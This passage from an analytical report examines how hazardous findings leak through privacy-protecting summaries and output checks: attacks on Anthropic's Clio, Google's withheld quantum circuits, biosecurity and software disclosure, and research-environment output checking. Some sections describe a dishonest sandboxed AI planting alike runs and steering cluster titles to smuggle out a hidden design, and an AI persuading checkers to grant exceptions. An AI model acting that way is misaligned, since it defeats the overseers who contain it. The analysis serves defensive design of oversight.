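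Noise protected against the attack better than the auditor did. With Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right against a version of Urania with ε = 25, which is a very weak privacy guarantee.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, wrote in *Research highlight* that researchers had known for decades that planted records can defeat minimum group sizes. The new part was using instructions to make a model reveal the one real record. He added that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, since Anthropic sampled the conversations and was probably not sharing the results publicly. But Anthropic had presented the design as safe even without those conditions.

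### The 2026 pilot and its audit

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large set of results from studies that three outside groups had designed: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic could not veto unwelcome findings. Its review covered only user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and anything that could help people break its rules.

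The researchers learned things that Anthropic's own reports might not have covered. For example, the Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Nobody could check a surprising category against the conversations behind it. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them. Anthropic also warns that if a question asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however minor. It therefore advises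 against using the categories to measure how common a harm is, which is often what an overseer wants to know.

Before publishing, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London to see whether they could identify users. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more on request. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

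The audit did not test the kind of attack that Annamalai and colleagues had used. Anthropic's threat model, which defines the attackers Clio must withstand, assumes a skilled outsider who knows how Clio works and can use public information and the best AI systems, but works only from the published clusters. The Imperial team tested finished results, so it could not plant conversations. It identified no one, which is good evidence about ordinary conversations but not about planted ones.

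Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Attackers do not know a study's question, and the company announces the sampling period only afterwards. The planted conversations also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass automated and human review.

The argument about review is the weakest. Annamalai and colleagues made a stealthier version of the attack, in which the summary looks like a request for help with a paper linking the disease to covid-19. With Claude models, only about 15% of these summaries mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms. A human reviewer would have little reason to remove such a summary, yet the attacker still got confident answers 25% of the time, all of them right, compared with 26% for the open version.

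Sampling is a much better defence. If a study uses 1% of the conversations from its period, the attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation gets in only one time in 100. If the attack then succeeds 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, it works against a chosen person about once in 5,000 attempts. An attacker who would accept anyone's secret might do better by targeting many people at once, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested this.

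Anthropic also accepts in its threat model that readers can sometimes work out a withheld count by subtraction, and treats this as harmful only if it exposes a person, a small group or an organisation.

### When the secret is a method

Clio's protections rely on sensitive information being rare, as one person's illness usually is within a cluster, but a dangerous method can be common. Suppose Clio summarises the runs from the sandbox in which 400 of 1,000 find the same shortcut. A cluster of those 400 runs would exceed a minimum cluster size of 50, and the summarising model would then have to describe what they have in common, which is the shortcut. The auditor would probably give the summary the highest privacy score, because a chemical or computing procedure doesn't identify anyone.

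The minimum size can even have the opposite of its intended effect, because a shortcut that succeeded in only 40 runs would stay hidden while a more reliable one would appear in the report. Raising the minimum, as Anthropic plans to do for privacy, would not help much. The owner would need a minimum above 400 to exclude the cluster of 400, and the report could then show at most two clusters from 1,000 runs.

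Some of Clio's instructions make this worse by directing the models to be specific about harmful subjects and to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This is sensible when the readers are safety staff deciding which accounts to investigate, but dangerous if the readers are not supposed to learn the method.

A sandboxed AI system could also plant records more easily than an outsider could. It writes all the runs itself, so it needs no fake accounts, and a rule that counts accounts is meaningless when one model did all the work. If the owner summarises every run, sampling gives no protection either. A dishonest system could word 50 runs alike to create a cluster and try to steer its title. Clio's titles can be up to ten words long, enough to include a number identifying one of 1,024 designs.

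Anthropic encountered a mild form of the problem in its pilot, when some clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Its staff read every cluster and shared most of those that described misuse. They redacted or removed a cluster only if it explained how people had evaded the safeguards, rather than just what they had attempted. Across the three studies, staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters they reviewed.

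For hazardous content, distinguishing the attempt from the method is more useful than any minimum size. But someone has to read the method to remove it, which gives one more person access to the hazard. Anthropic also gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction, so they could learn that some users had bypassed the safeguards, but not how they did it.

A sandbox's owner could instead release only counts for categories fixed in advance. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, sorts them with predefined labels and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. General labels, like Urania's fixed keywords, reveal no method. But they miss behaviour that nobody thought to list, and finding such behaviour was a main reason for building Clio.

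Clio also sorts its clusters into larger groups, so another option is to release only the broadest level of its results. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a WildChat user's question about reducing the computing resources needed to train a language model. The narrowest cluster is about technical guidance on developing language models, the next level up is about machine learning in general, and the top level is titled "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That title would give away no dangerous method, but it could describe almost anything a sandboxed AI system does.

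## Hazards that a reader can rebuild from a hint

A vague description protects a method only if the reader can't work out the rest. A specialist learns nothing from the phrase "machine learning," but the hint "there is a cheaper way to do this" may be enough to start a successful search. How much a sandbox can safely release about a hazard therefore depends on how much the reader still needs to learn, which may be far less than the full secret.

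### The length of the missing part

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi, so by this measure those digits contain little information. The conditional version, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. For a leak, x is the secret and y is the reader's prior knowledge.

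Suppose a full description of the dangerous design takes 100,000 bits. A reader who has never seen the list of 1,024 designs may need all of them. A reader with the list needs only the program "print design number 803", which takes 10 bits for the number plus a short fixed instruction. The small message criterion counts the bits in a leaked message, while K(x | y) measures how many bits a particular reader needs.

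Kolmogorov's measure ignores how long the program runs, which makes it misleading for any secret that a reader can recognise on sight. A cryptographic key is an example. A few lines of code that try every possible key will eventually print the right one, so its conditional complexity is tiny, but the program would run for longer than the age of the universe. Leonid Levin's version of the measure therefore adds the time:

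Kt = program length in bits + log2(number of steps)

One extra bit of hint is then worth as much as halving the search. For a reader who can test designs privately, this gives a simple rule:

hint needed = log2(plausible candidates) − log2(tests the reader can afford)

| Reader | Plausible candidates | Affordable tests | Hint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with the list | 1,024 | 1 | 10 bits |
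| Expert | 1,024 | 32 | 5 bits |
| Expert whose AI system makes tests eight times cheaper | 1,024 | 256 | 2 bits |
| The same expert, with a model that rules out three-quarters of the list | 256 | 256 | none |

Better tools help the reader by reducing both the effort each test takes and the number of candidates worth testing. They also work on old releases, which their owners can't take back. A report that left the reader 5 bits short becomes sufficient once each test takes 1/32 of the effort.

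A hint also helps a reader more if they start with a better chance of finding the secret. If a skilled reader already has a 40% chance of finding a secret method, a single bit can double that chance to 80%.

No program can calculate K for every input, but a project could test a proposed release by giving it to a strong AI model inside the sandbox, along with the public literature, and seeing whether the model reconstructs the hazard. Success would prove that the hint was long enough, which would be a good reason to withhold the release. Failure would show only that this model did not manage it in the time it had.

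### Google's withheld circuits

A case from 2026 shows how quickly specialists can fill in a missing part. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key and publishes a public key calculated from it. For the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, the best known general method of recovering the private key from the public one takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. A quantum computer running Shor's 1994 algorithm would need far fewer, but nobody has yet built one large enough.

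People who have to replace this cryptography want to know how large a quantum computer must be to break it. Researchers usually answer with the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) sharply lowered the estimates. The team, mostly from Google, had designed two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for a low gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. In Levin's measure, if each Toffoli gate counts as one step, the time term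 falls from 128 on an ordinary computer to about 26.

The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about nine minutes if it had done the first half of the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief with such a machine might redirect a payment before it went through.

Google's quantum researchers had published similar circuits in full before, but this time they gave only the estimates. They argued that the numbers should be public because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs will put off replacing their cryptography, but that the circuits themselves could help an attacker. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that the company had engaged with the US government,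 and urged other teams to follow the same practice.

Gidney (2026), who found the improvement, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he meant to publish the circuits as usual but met "pushback". The idea of withholding them came from others. He thought it possible, though not likely, that a large enough quantum computer could exist within years, and in that case some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time.

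Babbush and colleagues also worried that publishing an estimate without evidence could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed.

### How the proof works

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post from the security company Trail of Bits, explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two private numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. A reader can check the proof but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

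In Google's case the private input is a circuit, and the program is a simulator that tests it:

1. The program calculates a fingerprint of the circuit's file, which the team publishes. The team can't swap in another circuit later without changing the fingerprint.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so the team can't pick easy ones.
3. It runs the circuit on every input and counts the qubits and gates. If any answer is wrong or any count is over the stated limit, it stops with an error.
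4. Special software, called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, records each step of this run. Every step must follow from the one before, so a correct record satisfies a fixed set of equations. The software encodes the record so that a single false step would break those equations in many places, and a few random checks are then enough to expose it.
5. A final stage compresses the result into a short proof and mixes in random numbers, so that the proof reveals nothing about which valid circuit produced it.

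The tests allow a few mistakes because Shor's algorithm does too. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. A cheat could make trivial changes to a bad circuit to get new test inputs, but would need an infeasible number of attempts.

The proof covers only one operation, the addition of two points on the curve. The full algorithm performs it 28 times, each time with about 200,000 extra gates for table lookups. The smaller circuit has at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, so the total is at most about 81 million (28 × 2.9 million), within the announced 90 million.

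### What the statement gave away

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed two features of their design: the circuit does ordinary reversible arithmetic on quantum data, and it adds points in batches using tables. They considered neither surprising, since recent published designs do the same.

The counts were a stronger hint. Trail of Bits compared them with older designs and noted that one well-known division method needs about 512 extra qubits to make its steps reversible. A circuit based on that method with only 1,175 qubits would have to avoid using those extra qubits, so other researchers could infer from the published number which problem to solve.

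The statement also revealed that a solution existed. Suppose a rival team had thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that such a small circuit was possible. Google's proof made it practically certain, a gain of 4.3 bits of information that might persuade the team to spend a year on a problem they would otherwise have ignored.

The circuit is far larger. It has up to 17 million operations, and Google's simulator stores each as seven 32-bit numbers, so the file could be 476 megabytes. A security officer who judged the release by the size of the withheld file would have thought it extremely safe.

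### The forged proof

Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which Google's original checking software accepted. The proof described a circuit that beat both of Google's.

| | Google, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 0 |
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

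The company had found mistakes in the program that tests the circuit, but had made no discovery in quantum computing. The program carried out operations that had an invalid type number but didn't count them, which hid almost 6 million Toffoli gates. Another mistake let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, so the circuit could erase data, which a real quantum circuit can't do that simply.

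Google corrected the program in April, and its own results did not change. The mathematics had worked as intended in both cases, because it proves only that a particular program ran without an error. A reader who can't see the circuit has to trust that this program tests for the right thing. Trail of Bits found the mistakes because Google had published the program with good documentation, so keeping the circuit secret was workable only because the program that checked it was public.

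Babbush and colleagues also noted that the proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with the quantum computer they describe could, in principle, forge proofs.

### Rebuilt in two months

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, presents a complete design with code. The design needs slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates. The table gives the figures for one point addition and for the full algorithm.

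| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counted 63 days between the two publications.

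The main idea Schrottenloher needed was already public. A few months before the announcement, Google researchers had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that also depends on efficient multiplication. The paper explained how to save memory by recording the decisions in a standard division procedure and replaying them later. Gidney says the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could "put two and two together", and that he had not expected the secret to last the year.

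Google's researchers had withheld one document, but its most important idea was available in the earlier paper, which was part of y in Kolmogorov's terms. Given that paper and the published counts, the missing part was short enough for one specialist to supply in two months.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents spent about eight weeks improving a point-addition circuit. Anyone could build on the best entry so far. People chose directions, and the agents did much of the coding and testing. A scoring program that followed Google's testing method multiplied each circuit's qubits by its Toffoli gates, so lower scores were better. The best score fell from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion, half of Google's best figure of 2.99 billion.

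The contestants used Schrottenloher's published design, so their work was not a second independent reconstruction. Justin Drake co-wrote both the paper and Google's. Long and colleagues call the comparison with Google's figure contextual because the contest circuit solves a slightly easier version of the task. A version adapted to the full algorithm needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still below Google's figures.

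The contest shows the advantage of an automatic test, which lets an AI agent try thousands of changes and see at once which ones work. A proof of this kind needs such a test, and publishing the test gives other people the means to search. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) was citing designs that run the full algorithm with 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, less than half of Google's lower total.

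### Gidney's case against secrecy

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but concluded: "We should just publish openly." His reasons go beyond the earlier paper.

A team that hides an improvement to one circuit also has to hide it in its work on other circuits, because circuits for different purposes use the same adders, multipliers and tables. Google would have needed to hold back its paper on the unrelated algorithm, and perhaps other papers that used the same multiplier.

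Announcing that something is being kept secret also draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He traces the contest directly to Google's paper.

Knowing that an answer exists makes it easier to find. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Dantzig had no hint about the method, but he didn't spend time wondering whether the problems could be solved.

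Finally, criminals and hostile governments can use a proof to identify whom to threaten. This would matter most if large quantum computers already existed, because the secret would then have immediate value.

These arguments apply to announcements much shorter than Google's. A sandbox report consisting only of "we have found a shortcut" would also attract attention, confirm that the search can succeed and identify the people who know the answer. A checker looking for technical details would find none in it.

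### Dangerous research published in part

Biologists faced a similar choice over bird flu. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had modified the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

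Scientists who watch for dangerous strains in nature wanted those details to help them recognise one. Officials found no practical way to give the details to everyone who had a good reason to see them while keeping them from everyone else. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. By then it had been world news for half a year that such a virus was possible, so the redacted versions could not have kept that secret.

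In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of the molecules and did not publish the list. The list would help someone who has no such model, but someone who has one can produce another list and would learn from the paper that the attempt is worthwhile. The paper also alerted an industry that had hardly considered the risk, which required reporting that the experiment worked.

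Both cases had barriers besides missing information. Making a virus or a chemical takes materials, equipment and practical skill, just as running Google's circuit takes a quantum computer. A release can therefore supply all the missing information and still leave most readers unable to act. This protection is weakest for software, because the reader already has the necessary equipment.

### Notices about software flaws

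A vulnerability notice identifies a program with a security flaw, lists the affected versions and roughly describes the problem. Users need this information to decide whether to install an update. An attacker can use it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

In 2024 Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois measured how much public descriptions of security flaws help an AI agent exploit them. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws with the descriptions and only one without them. The descriptions, written for defenders, raised the agent's success rate 13-fold, or by 3.7 bits in the measure based on a reader's chance of success.

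In a larger test in 2025, Ullah and colleagues built a system of AI agents that starts from an entry in the public database of flaws and gathers the related material. It produced working exploits for 428 of 841 recent entries, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Both tests used older models. Current models need less help, so a description that was once too vague to be dangerous may now be dangerous.

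Software companies usually manage this risk by delaying the notice until an update is ready. Trail of Bits describes a common practice of waiting another 30 days before releasing technical details, to give users time to install the update. The delay works because it is short, has an end date and gives defenders something to do in the meantime. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can persuade people to install an update but does not replace eventual disclosure, which defenders also learn from.

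### Harmless items that are secret together

Some governments have a rule for facts that are dangerous only in combination. Under a 2009 US executive order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and does not appear in the individual items.

The screening order and the weekly flag are such a pair, and reviewers who check one item at a time will approve both. A list written for sharing, such as the nuclear risk indicators that a US agency gave Anthropic, has to be safe as a whole and when combined with whatever information its readers already have.

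The rule works best when the owner of the secret assembles the collection. Google's case was harder because the reader assembled it. The paper on the other algorithm was already public when the team decided to withhold the circuits, and no one could withdraw it. Searching a team's old papers for a useful idea used to take a specialist with time to spare. An AI system can now search all of them for each new announcement, so reviewers should assume that someone will use one to do this.

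### Silence and the December findings

Readers can also draw conclusions from what is missing. In October 2026, OpenAI released a list of 376 mathematical papers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, noted that the list lacked cryptography, a branch of mathematics where one might have expected results. On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to doubt that AI companies were hiding breakthroughs in encryption. A week later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

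Birch's suspicion was the better guide, but silence is an unreliable signal. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, notes that many of the rumours were unfounded and that some apparently came from misreading one researcher's predictions. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies made a statement. The companies' statement gave outsiders new information, but it also corrected false and more frightening stories.

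Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers had nothing to gain from the details. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and, as Birch reports, withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

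The December weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret, restricted access to the findings, and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They had planned to replace their own vulnerable cryptography several years from now, but moved that up to the first half of 2027.

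However, defenders can't act in complete secrecy. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting any certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for websites) that uses keys on a particular elliptic curve. Website owners need to know which curve so that they can replace the right certificates. The post cites "increased urgency" but does not mention the AI companies' findings. A reader who connects the announcement to those findings may be mistaken, but anyone looking for a weakness would notice the deadline.

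### When a delay is worth having

The strongest argument for withholding a method is that attackers need it, while defenders may need only a warning. This was true of Google's circuits, since a bank can replace its cryptography without knowing how to add points on a quantum computer. But replacement takes years (Google's target for its own systems is 2029), and the circuits stayed secret for only 63 days. No machine that existed then could have run them, so withholding them probably prevented no attacks.

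Openness had clearer benefits. Schrottenloher's code let other researchers confirm the estimates without trusting Google or its checking program, and the contest showed that the attack needs even fewer resources, which people planning replacements need to know. Gidney's conclusion therefore seems right here and in other cases where the attack is years away and experts can rebuild it in months.

The December findings are a better case for delay. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they don't say that an attack would require a quantum computer. They also disclosed much less than Google had. Schrottenloher had exact qubit and gate targets and a paper containing the main idea, whereas the companies didn't say in their December statement which algorithms are weak.

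The delay may still be short. If outsiders needed only 63 days, they would have the answer in early February 2027, before Chrome's deadline and before the two companies expect to finish their own replacements. The companies made their findings separately and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but another laboratory with a similar model might need no hint. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who warned that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

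A few months of secrecy could therefore help defenders, but much less if they wait for proof before acting. The companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Until the companies publish them, outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the replacements avoid them as completely as the companies say.

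## Checking outputs before release, and what overseers can still verify

Research facilities that hold health, tax and education records must regularly release results without revealing the records. They rely on output checking, in which a person or program reviews each result before it leaves the secure environment. A sandbox owner could copy much of this practice, although its designers meant it to protect people whose records are in a database, not to contain hazardous findings.

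### The Five Safes

Many of these facilities, which are known in the UK as trusted research environments, follow a framework called the Five Safes. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe its parts:

- **Safe data:** staff remove identifying details and supply no more data than a project needs.
- **Safe projects:** the facility approves each project and its use of the data.
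- **Safe people:** researchers have training and authorisation.
- **Safe settings:** data can enter or leave only through approved channels.
- **Safe outputs:** staff screen the results before release.

A sandbox provides only the fourth of these. For the fifth, two expert staff typically check each output, according to the *SACRO* project page from DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data.

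The checkers look first for small groups and dominant contributors. Common default limits require every figure in a table to cover at least ten people and the two largest contributors to supply less than 90% of any total. Facilities usually forbid maximums and minimums, because each is one person's value. A regression, which fits an equation to the data, must have at least ten more observations than coefficients. An equation with as many coefficients as observations could reproduce every person's value exactly.

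There are too many statistics to write a separate rule for each, so researchers have sorted them into 14 groups by the risks they share. A pie chart, for example, belongs with frequency tables because it reveals the same counts. Regression coefficients count as safe, while averages, totals and medians need checking. Two groups have no agreed classification yet, including cluster analysis, which Anthropic uses to summarise conversations.

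### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Some facilities treat these limits as fixed rules, while others treat them as a starting point and let researchers ask for exceptions. Preen and colleagues favour the second approach because a fixed rule is nearly always too strict or too loose. In their example, a zero in a table reveals something about everyone in a region if it shows that nobody there earns above a certain sum, but reveals nothing if it shows that nobody born without an organ developed cancer of that organ.

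The same is true of a sandbox. A reader can learn which route to avoid from "no run succeeded with method B", but "no run used equipment that the sandbox lacks" is harmless.

A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output is safe, that it matters, and that the case is unusual. The checker makes the final decision. This works reasonably well between trained people who will deal with each other again. It is riskier if an AI system is asking for the exception, because a capable model can write a plausible justification for almost anything. Preen and colleagues illustrate their software's exception command with the reason "Trust me, I'm a professor!", which the software records for the checker to judge. Fixed rules block more good results, but a persuasive justification cannot change their outcome.

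### An extra pair of eyes

That software came out of the SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project. Researchers type "acro" in front of their usual commands. The software runs the analysis, applies the facility's limits and marks the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. In one demonstration, it blanked 7 of the 24 averages in a table of grant income, six because they were based on too few contributors and one because a few large contributors dominated it. Researchers see the problem at once and can fix it before they submit anything.

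A pass means only that the output has met the minimum tests. The software does not compare one output with another, so it cannot detect differencing, the subtraction of one permitted figure from another. For example, it would pass both a weekly average for 320 designs and another for 384. It would also pass a count of 400 runs in which the same dangerous shortcut succeeded, because 400 is far above the minimum of ten.

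*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's 2023 final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, calls differencing "a major headache" for which facilities have no satisfactory solution. An automated check would need a detailed register of every earlier release and a standard description of every dataset. A sandbox that issues one fixed weekly report could keep such a register fairly easily, but a facility with hundreds of independent projects cannot.

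Published figures on workload and accuracy are scarce. Smith and colleagues report that checking could take more than ten days at some busy facilities, and that it usually took longer for trained AI models. The Grampian Data Safe Haven in north-east Scotland tried SACRO on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker, but gave no error rates. Comparing results with past decisions also cannot reveal unsafe outputs that the human checkers missed. A better test would plant outputs with known flaws among the real requests and count how many get through.

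The SACRO team consulted public panels about automation, and DARE UK's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) sets out the resulting principles. In the team's summary, the public needed to hear that software would support the staff and not replace them.

### A missing check at UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned the organisation that someone was offering participants' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The records had no names, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them. According to the oversight committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, people had used approved researchers' accounts to export the data from UK Biobank's secure online platform.

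The platform's rules prohibited researchers from downloading individual records but allowed them to download their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained records. UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications. Raw data could therefore leave in another file even if every published paper was harmless.

UK Biobank closed the platform. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that it first planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. A size limit makes it hard to remove half a million records, but like a bandwidth limit, it doesn't prevent a ten-bit secret from leaking. The committee went further and said the platform would stay shut until an output check was in place, probably a manual one at first. An automated system is due in early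 2027. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) says a phased reopening is planned to start in September 2026.

The committee expected manual checks to be "very resource intensive". UK Biobank had notified 28,582 researchers of the closure. If each researcher exported one file a month, and two people each spent half an hour checking it, the checks would need about 190 full-time staff.

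### When the output is a trained model

A checker can read a table, but a trained model is a long list of numbers that a person can't interpret by reading. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that facilities had no mature way of checking such models and relied on manual methods that were probably inadequate. Checking them still requires specialists, according to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*.

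Some models contain their training records. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by comparing them with stored patients, so exporting the model also exports those patients' records. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, and if only one person reaches the end of a branch, the tree can reveal information about them, just as a table cell with one contributor can. Large generative models can memorise passages of their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt.

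*GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations to facilities that want to release trained models. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* describes the aim as enabling facilities to support AI projects securely, which means planning for the risk before anyone trains a model. The SACRO team turned this work into software. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes one part that assesses the proposed training set-up, so that researchers don't spend money on a model that will fail the check. Another part attacks the finished model.

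Attackers usually try to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Smith and colleagues warn that machine learning researchers tend to report how well this works on average, while a facility has to worry about the most exposed person. For models built from decision trees, Smith and colleagues could accurately predict which settings would make a model unnecessarily risky, and the risk was only weakly related to how well the model performed. A researcher can therefore often choose a safer model with little loss of performance.

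An attack that succeeds is a good reason to refuse release, but one that fails shows only that this attack failed. The person who receives the model can go on trying new ones for years. Several organisations have therefore stopped trying to check models and simply keep them in:

- Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train models inside its environment and export suitable test results, but not the models.
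- UK LLC, which holds data from long-running health studies, lets researchers bring models in but not take them out.
- UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats a model that can reproduce participants' data as equivalent to the data, so researchers may not pass it on.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took a similar position in March 2025. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on its controlled genetic data, including the model's parameters, as a derivative of that data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators approved for the same data, and may not keep it after the project closes. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025)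 called this a temporary pause and asked for ideas on preventing leaks. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader data policy that lists 11 types of data to protect but does not include trained models among them.

All these tests and rules are designed to detect traces of individuals. A model trained on the 1,000 sandboxed runs could pass all of them and still have learned the shortcut that 400 of the runs share. To check for that, someone who knows what the hazard is would have to query the model about it.

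### A classifier built from a classified list

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration had to use classified knowledge to develop a classifier without including that knowledge in it. The agency's staff first spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment for dangerous nuclear information. The agency then wrote a list of risk indicators that it could share. It also supplied example prompts, which Anthropic expanded into a set of synthetic prompts for testing. After each round of scores, the agency gave feedback and Anthropic refined the classifier.

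The classifier labelled 96.2% of the artificial prompts correctly. Since it detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, almost three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. In real traffic, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare, so overall accuracy there depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, and the test provides little information about that. If the test used 300 prompts, for example, about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 30 would have a 7% chance of flagging none of them.

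Outsiders can't check much more than this arithmetic, because Anthropic has published neither the indicators nor the prompts. They can't tell whether the prompts were easy or covered the most important routes to a weapon. Anthropic may not know either. If the agency left an indicator off the list because naming it would reveal a classified fact, Anthropic couldn't train the classifier on it or notice that it was missing.

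The best evidence came by accident, when the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts written by Anthropic staff who were testing the company's systems and did not know about the classifier. This was a blind test, though Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it involved. The company also found a way to correct some of the false alarms about Middle East news. When a second system summarised several flagged conversations together, it labelled them as discussions of current events.

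### The green light on a sealed box

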